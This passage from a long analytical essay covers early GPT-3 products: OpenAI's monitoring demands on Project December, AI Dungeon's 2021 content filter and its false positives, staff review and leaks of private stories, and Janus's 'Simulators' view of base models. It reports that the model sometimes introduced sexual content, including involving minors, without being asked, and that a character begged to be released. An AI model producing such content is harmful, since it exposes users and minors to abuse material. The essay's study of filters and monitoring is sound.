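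Barbeau's reaction is therefore good evidence that the text could move him, but weaker evidence that it resembled Jessica. Testing the resemblance would require people who had known her to compare the character's lines with those of a character based on a stranger, without knowing which was which.

### The end of Rohrer's access to GPT-3

By the time of the CodeNewbie interview, OpenAI had warned Rohrer that it would cut off Project December's access to its API unless he recorded and monitored all conversations and flagged some of them. He refused, calling this a gross violation of users' privacy, and he thought what people typed into their own computers was their own business.

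According to Rohrer, OpenAI worried that users would act on a character's advice. For example, a depressed person might ask whether to commit suicide, and the character might tell them to go ahead. Rohrer took this example seriously but scorned another, in which a character tells someone how to vote.

NDTV reported that OpenAI had given Rohrer the choice of diluting Project December to prevent misuse or shutting it down, and that it withdrew his access after he refused to add an automated monitoring tool. In early September 2021, he moved the site to a different model, which he called the G4 engine.

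*The Making of Digital Ghosts* gives another reason for OpenAI's decision, a concern about bots that imitate real people without their explicit consent. Rohrer did not mention this in the interview. His account is closer to the events than the paper's, which cites an earlier academic work, but he was also a party to the dispute. In a general account of its safety work, OpenAI lists self-harm among the subjects its automated classifiers screen for, which fits the first worry Rohrer described. It also admits that it is difficult to classify individual outputs reliably.

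Project December's conversations offer reasons both for and against monitoring. Samantha and HAL tended to go along with whatever the user suggested, which would be dangerous if the user were suicidal. But Barbeau had typed some of the most private thoughts of his life into the site, and a monitoring system would have recorded them.

Rohrer's wife had a different objection, that selling simulations of the dead would exploit people's grief, though she did not say Barbeau had done anything wrong. She had thought of such simulations before Rohrer saw Barbeau's post, but kept the idea from him because she knew he would try it. Project December now invites users to "simulate the dead" for a small fee, according to *The Making of Digital Ghosts*.

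### Opposite characters from the same model

A friend asked Rohrer whether he could create an AI that was truly suffering. Rohrer wrote one and said that its description differed from Samantha's by only a few words. Samantha had told him that she loved the way she lived and was glad she could talk to people. The new character begged him to release it and called him a monster for keeping it there.

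If GPT-3 had feelings of its own about being in Project December, at least one of these characters misreported them. Rohrer found it hard to imagine that a few introductory words could create suffering, although he still found the conversation awful. The characters' conflicting accounts cannot settle whether a model feels anything, but they make a character's own statements poor evidence on the question.

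The contrast is also evidence that the characters don't share a single underlying speaker, though Rohrer reported no repeated trials and the descriptions specified opposite moods. A better test would use many descriptions that omit mood and captivity, and count how often the characters ask to leave.

A short description is enough because the model has already learned from a vast range of writing how friends, villains and prisoners talk. Rohrer made a similar point when he argued against removing racist texts from training data. He asked who would play Hitler in an AI version of the satirical film *Jojo Rabbit* if developers took out everything Hitler wrote.

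Samantha's friendliness came from a few lines that Rohrer had written, and he could have replaced them without changing the model. A user who talked only to Samantha would have found the same friendly character on every visit, and could easily have concluded that GPT-3 itself was like that.

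## The 2021 content filter and the dispute over generated material

In April 2021 OpenAI warned Latitude that some AI Dungeon players were generating sexual content involving minors. Latitude switched on a filter and had staff read stories it flagged, the kind of monitoring Jason Rohrer refused to add to Project December. Many players were furious. Some had received warnings over harmless stories, and others complained that Latitude was blaming them for text the model had written.

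Judging that complaint requires knowing why the model wrote the text. The player's requests, the stories Latitude used for fine-tuning, and GPT-3's original training could all have contributed, and a transcript rarely shows how much each did.

### OpenAI's warning

Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reports that OpenAI found the material with a new monitoring system and asked Latitude to act immediately. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the magazine that some decisions about content are difficult, "but not this one".

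Latitude later gave a different account of how the talks began. In *OpenAI and Filters*, an apology to players, the company writes that in early 2021 it noticed such material in stories players had published and approached OpenAI itself. The two accounts are compatible if Latitude raised the published stories first and OpenAI's monitoring then found more such material. Every request to GPT-3 passed through OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could also check unpublished stories.

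Neither company had good reason to be surprised. Within days of the December 2019 release, Walton acknowledged that several players had sent him sexual text from the game that made them deeply uncomfortable. In the game's early months, players also reported that it sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. According to Wired, OpenAI required most of its customers to filter profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but made an exception for Latitude.

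Latitude's staff had banned players they knew had generated sexual content involving children. But in February 2021 Walton told the magazine Utah Business that Latitude would rather help players avoid content they disliked than "clamp down on things".

Two months later, OpenAI gave Latitude a choice between quickly building its own filter and adopting OpenAI's. Latitude considered OpenAI's filter too strict because it also blocked sex between adults and ordinary fantasy violence. That is plausible, since the filters on OpenAI's API still disrupted combat scenes in a role-playing game in user tests for *Static Vs. Agentic Game Master AI for Facilitating Solo Role-Playing Experiences* (2025). Latitude hurriedly built its own filter because it believed OpenAI might otherwise shut the game down. In early May, however, an OpenAI spokesperson told Wired that Latitude had to use OpenAI's filtering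 technology.

### The filter of 26 April

Latitude switched on its filter on Monday 26 April without telling players. Some who were writing sexual stories began to see the message "The AI doesn't know what to say" and started guessing at the reason. The next day, in a statement quoted in Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*, Latitude described the filter as a test aimed at sexual content involving minors and admitted that the lack of warning had caught players and volunteer moderators "off guard". Latitude promised to keep allowing violence, profanity and sex between consenting adults.

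One account from the time dates the filter and the statement a day later. The earlier dates are more likely because the news site ActuIA also dates the statement to Tuesday, and Utah Business quotes a player who was already complaining about censorship on 26 April. The player thought almost everyone could accept a ban on sexual content involving minors, but expected Latitude to keep extending it to other subjects.

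The game's rating in Google's app store fell from a high of 4.8 to 2.6, but this is a poor measure of how many players objected, because angry players were deliberately driving it down. Volunteers who ran an unofficial Discord chat server for players effectively closed it so that they could sleep. More than 6,000 people joined the server of a rival called NovelAI in a few days, before it had released a test version of its game, which was planned to use the open model GPT-Neo. Their joining is better evidence that many players wanted to leave AI Dungeon.

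### Why a filter flags a laptop

The filter's best-known false positive (harmless text wrongly flagged) was a sentence about an old computer, which TechSpot (2021) gives as "I turn on my 8-year-old laptop". Another player got a warning for a rude but harmless question about a British boy in a green jacket. One player told Vice that the filter had flagged a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle just after a swear word appeared. In another of this player's games, the filter blocked a mother from hugging her children goodbye before work.

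Latitude called the filter "simple" but did not publish its rules. Its mistakes suggest that it searched for words associated with children, such as an age below 18, and for words it counted as sexual, without working out how they were related. A sentence about turning on an eight-year-old laptop could match both, because "turn on" has a sexual meaning and eight is a child's age. A programmer could add an exception for laptops, but other players might mention a ten-year-old whisky or a scar from twelve years ago. Flagging less text would reduce these errors but let more prohibited text through. Vice found that players had already posted examples of prohibited text that the filter missed.

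Latitude's earlier word filters had been just as crude. In 2020, players noticed one that for a time replaced the word "rape" with "respect". The optional "safe mode" withheld replies containing certain words, and some players found that this improved the game's erotic writing, because the model still wrote about sex but used more euphemisms.

Screen Rant (2021) reported that false positives seemed to be the exception, while the players' forums were full of them. Both impressions could be accurate. Suppose that players type 1,000,000 inputs, of which 1,000 are prohibited, and that a filter catches 90% of the prohibited inputs and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. (These numbers are invented, since Latitude published no error rates.)

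| Input | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

The filter handles 99% of all inputs correctly, so a reviewer who plays for an hour might think it works well. But only 900 of the 10,890 flags are correct:

900 / 10,890 = 0.083

About eleven of every twelve flags are false, because harmless inputs are far more common than prohibited ones. Even if the filter wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless inputs, it would produce 999 false flags, more than the 900 correct ones.

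Long adventures make the problem worse for individual players. If every harmless input has a 1% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one in an adventure of 200 inputs is:

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.87

The errors would cluster in certain kinds of stories, so someone writing about a family might trigger the filter constantly, while someone exploring an empty spaceship might never see it.

The first version of Latitude's system also banned players automatically, and the company later admitted that it had banned some by mistake. Closing an account automatically requires a much more accurate filter than withholding a reply does.

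### Staff reading private stories

Latitude said in its statement that it reviewed flagged content to improve the filter, enforce its rules and comply with the law. It later explained on Discord that reviewers would stop reading if a flag looked wrong, but that if it looked right, they "may look at the user's other stories." This policy applied to unpublished stories.

Walton told Vice that people read stories only in the "very few cases" that broke the rules. This cannot be quite right, because reviewers have to read a passage to find out whether it breaks the rules. With a filter like the one in the example, most of the passages they read would be harmless.

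Many players treated the game as a private notebook. A player using the name Mimi, who estimated that she had written more than a million words with the game, told Wired that it had let her explore parts of her mind she had not known about. She and others accepted that Latitude should police public stories. A player who had experienced sexual abuse as a child told Vice that the game was therapeutically useful because players could pause or edit a scene at any point. The player compared the new policy to learning that "there was a hidden camera in the bedroom all along".

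The case for human review is that someone has to correct the filter's mistakes, such as banning a player for mentioning a laptop. But Latitude could have corrected wrongful bans by reviewing stories only when their authors appealed, without exposing the stories of players who didn't want them read. Latitude said it did not have this option because OpenAI required it to moderate stories manually.

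People outside Latitude also read players' stories. On 27 May 2021 the company learned that someone had posted about 100 extracts from them on 4chan. Latitude's *Taskup Data Incident* traces the leak to a contractor at Taskup, a firm working for OpenAI's data-labelling supplier. The contractor labelled text to help OpenAI learn to detect sexual content involving children. Latitude says OpenAI had shared the stories without Latitude's knowledge or permission.

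The contractor also claimed to have information that could identify a player. Latitude thought the player might have typed real names and places into a story, and said that nobody had made the information public. Latitude delayed telling players about the leak because its lawyers wanted to finish notifying European data protection authorities first and OpenAI had to approve its announcements. The company later called the delay a mistake.

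### The exposed adventures

A separate security flaw made the privacy dispute worse. Symmetrical Data Security's *AI Dungeon Public Disclosure Vulnerability Report* (2021) reproduces the findings of a security researcher called AetherDevSecOps, who discovered on 18 April that anyone could obtain unpublished stories in bulk from Latitude's servers. The researcher told Latitude the next day and published the report on 28 April, after the company had fixed the flaw. The researcher had found the same flaw once before, and published the report to press Latitude to take security more seriously.

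The fault put stories going back to December 2019 at risk, and the game held about 50 million adventures. AetherDevSecOps downloaded the roughly 343,000 adventures, containing 12 million actions, that players had created over four days in April. The analysis excluded the model's replies, opening texts, multiplayer games, copies of other adventures and any adventures beyond five per user. This left 188,000 adventures and 3.9 million lines typed by players.

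AetherDevSecOps then counted how many adventures contained each short phrase. "You summon a", for example, appeared in 1,198 adventures, or 0.6% of the sample. The published data omitted any phrase that occurred in fewer than ten adventures, so that nobody could use a rare phrase to identify a player. The researcher also searched the players' lines for sexual words:

| Rule | Adventures | Share |
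|---|---|---|
| At least one word with only a sexual use | 59,100 | 31.4% |
| At least one such word, or a word that is sometimes sexual | 87,300 | 46.3% |

AetherDevSecOps called these figures lower bounds because the word list was incomplete. The 46.3% is doubtful as a lower bound because it also includes adventures where an ambiguous word had an innocent meaning. The 31.4% is more reliable, though a single word was enough for an adventure to be counted, and players typed about 20 lines per adventure on average.

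The report's figures are shares of adventures, not of people, so they don't establish its conclusion that almost half of the game's users were also involved in such stories. If 20 players each wrote five sexual adventures and 80 players each wrote one adventure of another kind, 100 of the 180 adventures (56%) would be sexual, although only 20% of the players would have written them.

The figures cover all sexual content, most of which Latitude allowed, so they also do not measure how much prohibited material the game contained. They show that a large share of the private stories contained text their authors would not want a stranger to read. AetherDevSecOps therefore found it "shocking" that Latitude had just given its staff permission to read those stories.

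The sample contains nearly a million player inputs a day, about as many as the earlier example. If a reviewer spent 30 seconds on each of the 10,890 flags in that example, checking one day's flags would take 91 hours, or a full working day for eleven people, at a company that had 20 employees.

Latitude's *2021 API Vulnerability* confirms that the fault existed and says that, to the company's knowledge, nobody else used it to take data. It dates the researcher's access to 15–19 April, but that is when players created the stories. The researcher, AetherDevSecOps, collected them within a few hours on 18 and 19 April and reported deleting them after the analysis.

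### Who or what introduced the material

Some players asked for sexual content involving minors. OpenAI's monitoring found that they were typing words that led the game to produce it. But the model also introduced sexual content on its own. Wired describes players who mounted a dragon to travel and found that the story had turned sexual. The same thing happened to the reporter for Utah Business on her first attempt with safe mode off, when an adventure about a princess saving her kingdom became extremely graphic. Screen Rant reported that some innocent scenes with child characters had become sexual without prompting.

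AetherDevSecOps's figures cannot show how often this happened, because the analysis left out everything the model wrote. Utah Business states that most of the pornographic text came from the AI, but so did most text of almost any kind in the game, since a player may type six words and receive a paragraph. Nobody published a count of how often the model, rather than the player, first turned the story towards sex, which is the figure that matters.

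Even a rare tendency would have produced many complaints. Suppose that one reply in a thousand takes a sexual turn nobody asked for. The chance of at least one in an adventure of 200 replies is:

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ = 0.18

A million replies a day would include about 1,000 such turns. The players' reports are good evidence that the model did this, but not that it did so often.

Players suspected the amateur stories that Latitude had used to fine-tune the model, and they were at least partly right. Community members found unsafe material in the stories. Latitude admits it should have screened them before using them, and says it removed the unsafe ones and trained a new model. Fine-tuning had made Count Grey likely to appear in unrelated adventures, and it could have made sexual scenes more likely in the same way.

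After the retraining, the game still produced prohibited text, and some players were banned for text they had not written. Latitude attributes this to unsafe data that a further review also found in OpenAI's base model. This is reasonable evidence that the base model was a second source of the problem, although Latitude does not explain how it examined the model or how much the retraining helped. Latitude also had an interest in sharing the blame with OpenAI, which by then was no longer its main supplier.

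Language models could also produce toxic text without Latitude's stories. One study gave five models, including one from OpenAI, passages from the web to continue, and all five could produce toxic text. Suchin Gururangan, a University of Washington researcher who worked on the study, told Wired that it is hard to know how such models will behave "in the wild". The study covered toxic language in general, so it does not show how readily a base model would write sexual content involving minors.

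Users of later companion chatbots have made similar complaints. In *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance with AI, some users described uninvited sexual advances. Others complained that a filter deleted replies in which two characters merely went to the bedroom together. The study cannot show how common these problems are, because people post about what annoys them. But the complaints concern companies uninvolved in Latitude's fine-tuning, which makes it less likely that the stories Latitude used were the whole explanation.

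An experimenter could have separated the sources by comparing models on the same openings, as with the game's sinister scientists. If GPT-3 without fine-tuning had produced many sexual turns, that would have pointed to its original training. If the retrained model had produced far fewer than Latitude's original model, that would have pointed to the removed stories.

Unwanted sexual scenes could recur without being anyone's aim, just as Count Grey did, though a player who kept running into them might have concluded that the AI had a sexual obsession of its own. Better evidence of an aim would be characters who worked towards a sexual scene by different routes after the player had repeatedly changed the subject, but none of the published accounts describes that.

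### Player, developer and supplier

A player could delete or reroll any reply, so someone who kept a prohibited passage and built on it had made a choice. This is a good argument for holding players responsible for material they asked for or continued. It doesn't justify penalising players for a model-written passage they haven't yet had a chance to remove.

*The Ethics of AI in Games* (2023) argues that Latitude's policy made users fully responsible for stories that its algorithm had helped write. AetherDevSecOps could separate the players' lines from the model's, so Latitude's records evidently distinguished them. A reviewer could have checked who had introduced the subject before banning anyone. Some cases would still have been difficult, since a player can lead the model towards a subject through hints.

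Some players also questioned whether private fiction should concern anyone else. One asked Latitude on Twitter how the filter would protect any real person. That is a strong objection to bans and to reading people's stories, but a much weaker one to the filter itself, because a company doesn't need to prove that a private story harms someone before declining to write part of it.

Latitude's best defence is that it was a small company with a short deadline and a supplier that could close its game. Walton also told Utah Business that the makers of a traditional game start with nothing and add each possibility, whereas with AI "you start out with everything possible" and have to add limits. This explains why a complete filter was hard to build, but it does not excuse the fine-tuning, in which Latitude itself added the unsafe stories. Latitude could also have told players about the filter in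 advance despite the deadline, and it had known about unwanted sexual content for 16 months.

OpenAI could reply that it supplied a general tool and saw only the text that Latitude's software sent. Latitude ran the accounts, designed the game and knew what each player had typed, so it was better placed to deal with individual players. OpenAI also acted once its monitoring found the material. But it had trained GPT-3 on web text that included unsafe material, exempted Latitude from the filters that most customers used, and promoted AI Dungeon as an example of what its technology could do. Only OpenAI could retrain GPT-3, though Latitude could clean its own fine-tuning data.

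Responsibility therefore depends on how the passage was produced. Players are responsible for what they requested or chose to develop. The April 2021 policy penalised only them, although Latitude is responsible for the stories it used for fine-tuning and for wrongful bans, and OpenAI for what GPT-3 had learned before Latitude received it.

### The August arrangement and the present rules

In August 2021 Latitude ended its manual review of stories. Under an arrangement with OpenAI that month, the game sent requests flagged by the filter to Latitude's own models instead of OpenAI's. This made false positives less serious. A player whose story was flagged for mentioning an 8-year-old laptop would get a reply from a different model, and no reviewer would read the story.

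The arrangement also makes later transcripts harder to use as evidence. Two replies in the same adventure could come from different companies' models because of one word in the player's input. If a character suddenly became duller or changed its mind, the change of model might be the cause.

Latitude later moved to other main suppliers and says the game no longer depends on any single one. It also adopted what it calls the "Walls Approach", which limits what the AI can write instead of punishing players. Latitude's *How does content moderation work?* states that the company never moderates unpublished single-player stories, and that nothing a player does in them can lead to a flag, suspension or ban. Latitude still prohibits the AI from producing content that promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children. The company encrypts stored stories, but its software must decrypt the parts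 the model needs to read.

The game now generates several possible replies to each input, so that if the filter rejects one, it can show another. Suppose that the filter wrongly rejects 10% of replies to a harmless input, and that the game generates three. If the errors were independent, the chance of losing all three would be:

0.1³ = 0.001

The real chance would be higher, because the three replies continue the same text and may all mention the same laptop. If none passes, the player sees a message explaining the problem.

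Players can also choose how much sexual, hateful or violent content the AI may write. Latitude acknowledges in *Managing content safety in AI Dungeon* that the old safe mode did not work well enough and that some players encountered uncomfortable material with it on. The company now sends the model's replies to Hive, an outside firm whose software scores them for safety. Latitude says Hive deletes the text immediately and doesn't use it for training.

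At every safety setting, a separate filter screens for sexual content involving minors. Latitude admits in *What are the AI Safety Settings?* that this filter is not always accurate. When it stops a story by mistake, the player can press a button that continues the story and sends it anonymously "for review".

This seems to conflict with the moderation page, which says that humans never review such cases. Latitude's *Does the team behind AI Dungeon read my unpublished content?* says that staff read players' text only when a player gives permission during a support request or submits it as feedback. Latitude may count pressing the button as submitting feedback, which would explain the apparent conflict. A player who just wants to continue the story could easily press it without realising that someone might read the text.

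Published stories have stricter rules. Latitude's *Community Guidelines* forbid sexual content involving real or fictional minors, and a note that all the characters are adults does not exempt a story that implies otherwise. Latitude can remove published material or stop a user from publishing, and it can ban users for especially serious or frequent violations. Users can ask a person to review a decision by the automated rating tool.

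The present system is much better for private players than the April 2021 system, but it makes the model's tendencies harder to observe. In 2020, a player who rerolled a reply knew about the discarded version. Now the software can reject a reply before the player sees it, so a player who never sees unwanted sexual scenes cannot tell whether the model has stopped writing them or the filter is removing them.

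## From playing the game to the view of GPT as a simulator

In the summer of 2020, an old school friend introduced an amateur optics researcher, who writes online as Janus, to GPT-3. Janus started with AI Dungeon and spent hundreds of hours generating text. OpenAI later gave Janus direct access to GPT-3, without Latitude's changes. Janus then built Loom, a program for generating and comparing many continuations of one text. In 2022 Janus published "Simulators", an essay that remains influential among people who study base models.

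### A tree of continuations

When an AI Dungeon player rerolls a reply, the game throws the old one away. Loom keeps every continuation and lets the user go on from any of them. The user chooses how many continuations to generate from a passage, and can edit them or move them to another part of the tree. A small tree might begin with the words "The letter was addressed to my grandmother, who":

- "had been dead for ten years."
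  - "I opened it at the kitchen table."
  - "The postman would not take it back."
- "never read her post."
  - "She kept it in the piano stool, sorted by year."
  - "So I read it to her."
- "recognised the handwriting at once."
  - "She put it straight in the stove."
  - "She asked me to leave the room."

These nine passages make six stories. An AI Dungeon player who reached the stove would have posted only one of them, about a woman with something to hide. The tree shows that the opening was consistent with her being either alive or dead.

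Trees grow quickly. With three continuations of every passage, four rounds produce:

3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 passages

At 50 words each, that is 6,000 words, of which any one story uses 200.

A saved tree is much better evidence than a single transcript, but it can still be misleading because users mostly extend the branches they like. If someone extends only the branches in which the grandmother is alive, she will be alive in most of the tree, whatever probabilities the model assigned. A fair count would compare only continuations the model generated from the same passage, including any the user deleted.

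### One text, many continuations

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Multiversal views on language models*, set out the theory behind this kind of tool. A text has many plausible continuations, each with its own probability, and sampling one hides the rest. Reynolds and McDonell call the full tree of continuations a "multiverse" and compare it to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a measurement occurs in a separate branch of reality. The comparison is loose, because a branch of a story does not exist until someone generates it.

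They distinguish uncertainty about what will happen next from uncertainty about what is already true in the story. In one of their examples, a mysterious mentor may be good or evil. Suppose that the text so far fits both equally well, and that an evil mentor would betray the hero in 80% of continuations and a good one in 10%. The share of branches with a betrayal is:

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45

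In 89% of those branches (0.40 / 0.45), the mentor is evil. Someone who reads only one branch will probably conclude that the mentor was evil all along, although the opening fit a good mentor just as well. For the same reason, a character in an AI Dungeon transcript can seem to have had a fixed nature from the start.

This describes the possible stories, but it doesn't show that the network represents a good mentor and an evil one separately. A network that had learned only that 45% of such stories lead to a betrayal could produce betrayals at the same rate.

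Reynolds and McDonell also considered where a tree should branch. After "the United States of", nearly all the probability goes to "America", and forcing a second branch there would produce nonsense. Their method draws different tokens until their combined probability passes a threshold. In the earlier example of the chest, with a threshold of 0.9, the software would create branches for the sword (0.5), the letter (0.3) and the snake (0.2). This is useful to a writer, but anyone counting the branches would think a snake was as likely as a sword.

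Five people tested the writing tool that Reynolds and McDonell built on GPT-3. They produced the equivalent of thousands of pages, and three of them reported a new sense of creative freedom. Reynolds and McDonell were surprised at how easily the stories stayed coherent, even though the early chapters no longer fitted in GPT-3's context window. They attribute this partly to the users' choices. Suppose that a character's brother died in a chapter the model can no longer read, and that only a quarter of new continuations happen to fit his death. The chance that at least one of eight does is:

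1 − 0.75⁸ = 0.90

When the user picks a continuation that fits earlier events, the story appears consistent. It is coherent, but the user and the model produce that coherence together. Reynolds and McDonell warned that a tool that makes generating easy and editing hard encourages users to be passive, as in an open-ended text adventure. But even passive users shape the characters by choosing among branches.

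### Five numbers in order

Janus also measured how much the prompt affects a skill. The task was to put a list of five whole numbers in order.

| Prompt | Lists GPT-3 sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| Plain description of the task | 28% |
| Ten solved examples | 50% |
| Text like Python documentation, with no solved examples | 76% |

Five different numbers have 120 possible orders, so random guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time. GPT-3 therefore had some ability to sort with all three prompts. The largest gap, between 28% and 76%, is unlikely to be due to chance, since it would be more than five standard errors even if Janus had tested only 50 lists with each prompt. With that sample size, the gap between 28% and 50% would be a little over two standard errors, so chance would be much harder to rule out.

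Documentation for Python, a programming language, often shows a command followed by its result. Aivean's *Evaluate Codex accuracy on random list sorting task* (2021) uses a prompt in this format for Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code. The prompt explains what Python's sort function does, then gives a list, a call to the function and an arrow. The sorted list comes next.

In real documentation, the text after such an arrow is nearly always correct. After a plain request to sort some numbers, a web page might contain a wrong answer, a complaint about homework or another list. A model trained to predict text should therefore give the right order a higher probability after documentation than after a plain request. This is the main argument that GPT-3's ability depended on the kind of text it was continuing. Janus added that the documentation contained no extra information about how to sort,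 so GPT-3 could not have learned the method from it.

But the documentation may have helped by making the request clearer. Aivean's prompt states that the smallest number comes first and the largest last. Suppose that GPT-3 sorts 80% of lists correctly whenever it attempts the task, and otherwise writes something irrelevant. Janus's three scores would then follow from different rates of attempting it:

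0.35 × 0.8 = 0.28

0.625 × 0.8 = 0.50

0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76

The blogger nostalgebraist describes something similar in Janus's translation tests in *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]* (2021). Without examples, GPT-3 sometimes answered a French sentence with a blank line or more French. These replies count as terrible translations in an average score, although GPT-3 had not translated anything. This fits Reynolds and McDonell's argument that solved examples in a prompt can help a model find a task it has already learned, instead of teaching it a new one.

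Reading the wrong answers would help distinguish between the explanations. If most contained the right five numbers in the wrong order, GPT-3 had interpreted the request correctly but failed to sort. If most were unrelated text, the clearer request would explain the improvement.

nostalgebraist offered another explanation, that GPT-3 had no general method for sorting. It had seen many programming tutorials with short lists before and after sorting, and a blend of these memories could give the right answer for small numbers. If so, its accuracy should fall sharply for lists that tutorials rarely contain, such as long lists or lists of very large numbers. A gradual decline would fit a general but unreliable method better.

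The result also may not apply to other models. Someone later repeated the test on davinci-002, a newer OpenAI base model, and found that it sorted five numbers easily with any of the prompts. For lists of ten, it got about 60% right with either the plain description or the documentation, but only about 25% with 32 solved examples. On Mixtral, another base model, the prompts made no clear difference. In other tests, such as answering questions and summarising, prompts written as code did not consistently beat prompts in ordinary language.

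Janus's figures are therefore good evidence about the original GPT-3, but not about every language model. They show that one failed prompt was a poor measure of what GPT-3 could do. Repeated failure with many well-designed prompts, however, is good evidence that a model lacks a skill. The July 2020 post *GPT-3*, which compared four slightly different openings for a story, said that a failure proves only that the prompt did not work. That claim is too strong, because it would mean that no result could count against the model.

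The opinions GPT expresses depend on the prompt in the same way. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' GPT Wrangling* (2022) reports that an older version of GPT-3 continued the words "Here is the answer to the question of whether God exists" with something like an average Facebook comment on theology. That opening is typical of someone with a confident opinion and an audience, so the reply is evidence about that kind of writing and hardly any evidence of GPT-3's religious beliefs.

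### Role-player, crowd or neither

By late 2021, several people who had read a great deal of GPT-3's output had tried to explain what produced its characters. Gwern Branwen, the writer who recorded the players' arithmetic discoveries, thought of GPT-3 as an agent that wants to role-play accurately. In this view, the wizard and the physicist have different aims, but the same agent plays both and always wants to play its current part well.

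The account fits how quickly GPT-3 could change character. One defender of a similar view pointed out that typing "Hitler says" is enough to select a speaker. The phrase contains less than 40 bits of information, and 40 bits can distinguish about a trillion possibilities (2⁴⁰). A skilled actor would also change parts on a short cue, so rapid changes of character are not evidence against GPT-3 being a role-player.

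nostalgebraist ran a Tumblr bot on a series of language models and had read tens of thousands of their samples. In this output, nost saw "no single, stable trove of skills", only success and failure at "imitating ten thousand different kinds of people". The imitations seemed nearly independent of one another.

One GPT-3 sample begins as a nearly exact copy of the Wikipedia article on the sixth Harry Potter film. The plot summary then turns into fan fiction, in which Dumbledore dies and is later alive in the hospital wing. The sample ends as a cheerful review that describes the film as humorous. A role-player trying to imitate an encyclopedia would not have switched to a review. But this was an unusually bad sample that nost had searched for, and a role-player with a poor memory could also have lost track of who was dead.

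nost also distrusted a popular way of measuring progress, which was to count how many samples a person must read to find a good one. Gwern had read 50 to 100 poems from the full GPT-2 for each one worth keeping, but only three to five from GPT-3. nost accepted that the larger model failed less often, but thought its failures were just as senseless. Two students can both score 50% on a maths test, one because she never learned half the methods and the other because he loses each method at random. The scores alone do not reveal the difference.

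Replying to nostalgebraist's post, Janus agreed that GPT-3's abilities were scattered and wrote that there was "no core, no unified self" in its knowledge and skills as well as its aims. Janus rejected Gwern's view of GPT-3 as a role-player because some characters could not use knowledge that would clearly have improved the imitation, while other characters could. Suppose a physicist in one story gets a sum wrong and a wolf girl in another gets it right. A good actor with access to all the model's knowledge would have had the physicist get it right too.

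That is a good argument against an all-knowing role-player but a weaker argument against a limited one. People also forget a name in one setting and remember it in another, and we don't conclude from this that they have no self. Janus and nostalgebraist disagreed mainly about what larger models would be like. Janus expected the scattered abilities to become more unified, whereas nostalgebraist expected the models to become more reliable without becoming smarter in any new way.

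| Account | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that wants to role-play accurately (Gwern) | Characters differ, but each can use whatever the model knows that suits the part | Expert characters that keep missing facts other characters know |
| Many loosely connected imitations (nostalgebraist) | Skills vary with the kind of text, and larger models fail less often but just as senselessly | Larger models with skills that hold steady across many kinds of text |
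| No unified self (Janus) | GPT-3's skills and aims vary with the text, but larger models become more unified | One aim that recurs in unrelated GPT-3 characters, or much larger models with equally scattered skills |

A test of shared knowledge could help to decide between them. Suppose that a physicist and a librarian each answer the same 100 general questions, and each gets 70 right. If both draw on one store of knowledge, they should get the same 70 right. If their knowledge is completely independent, the expected number that both get right is:

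100 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 49

A result near 70 would favour a shared store, and one near 49 would favour separate imitations. The tester would need to sample each answer many times. The questions would also have to be about equally difficult, since two separate imitations would both tend to get the easy ones right.

Shared knowledge would not prove that there is an agent that wants to use it. Janus later proposed a more specific consequence of Gwern's account, which is that an agent that wants to predict text well should try to make the text easier to predict. Suppose that human writers in a certain situation continue with a routine list 30% of the time and an original argument 70% of the time. A good predictor would give the list a probability of 0.3. An agent that wants to make its later predictions easier would give the list a higher probability, because lists are easier to predict.

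Such a test would need many situations of this kind, since any model misjudges some probabilities. The loops in AI Dungeon would be poor evidence that GPT is an agent. Repeated sentences are very easy to predict, but repetition in the prompt is enough to explain the loops.

The three writers based their accounts on unusually long experience with the models, not on tests like these. That experience is stronger evidence than one player's evening with the game, but readers cannot check how often the writers saw each pattern. nost conceded that a reader gets the sense of scattered imitations only after reading a very large number of samples.

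In the later sorting test, davinci-002 did equally well with the plain description and the documentation, which is some evidence for Janus's prediction that skills would become more unified. nostalgebraist's forecast that larger models would gain little abstract reasoning now looks wrong. Current models reason far better than GPT-3, although developers now train them on reasoning as well as on predicting text. nostalgebraist had already stopped endorsing some of the post's claims by the time it appeared in November 2021.

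### "Simulators"

Janus published "Simulators" in September 2022, after working on it at Conjecture, an AI safety company. According to Astral Codex Ten, writers in the 2010s debated which kind of hypothetical AI would be safest. These kinds included agents, which pursue their own goals, oracles, which answer questions, and genies, which carry out commands. Janus argued that GPT is none of these, although it can write characters that behave like any of them.

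GPT is poorly described as an oracle because its training rewards likely text, true or not. It is also poorly described as an agent because it learned from many writers with conflicting aims, and will write a character who wants peace as readily as one who wants war. The philosopher David Chalmers had made a similar point soon after GPT-3's release, when he compared it to a chameleon that can take the shape of many agents.

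Janus instead called GPT a simulator and the things it writes "simulacra", which include characters, storms, chat rooms and anything else a text can describe. In this view, GPT is like the laws of physics for the characters it writes. If a character fails an exam, the failure is the character's rather than GPT's, just as we don't blame the laws of physics when a student fails. GPT may also simulate another character who passes the same exam.

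Similarly, if a wizard in AI Dungeon longs for power, the longing is the wizard's, not the model's. The same model can write a contented shepherd next, or put both characters in the same scene. On this view, asking whether GPT-3 is honest makes no more sense than asking whether physics is honest, because the question applies only to a particular character in a particular text.

Janus acknowledged that the analogy does not simply carry over to knowledge. A student's knowledge of chemistry is in the student's brain, not in the laws of physics. But when GPT-3 writes a chemist character, the character's answers depend on what the model learned in training, so a correct answer reveals something about the model. A wrong answer reveals less, because another character might have answered correctly.

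Janus drew much of this view from play. The essay says the word "simulator" came naturally after hours of generating text, sometimes in sessions of hundreds of pages. In those sessions, characters disappeared when the scene changed, and several characters with opposed aims could share one story. The model also put obstacles in a character's way because the plot made them likely. The computer that switched off during a player's interview with an AI character fits this pattern.

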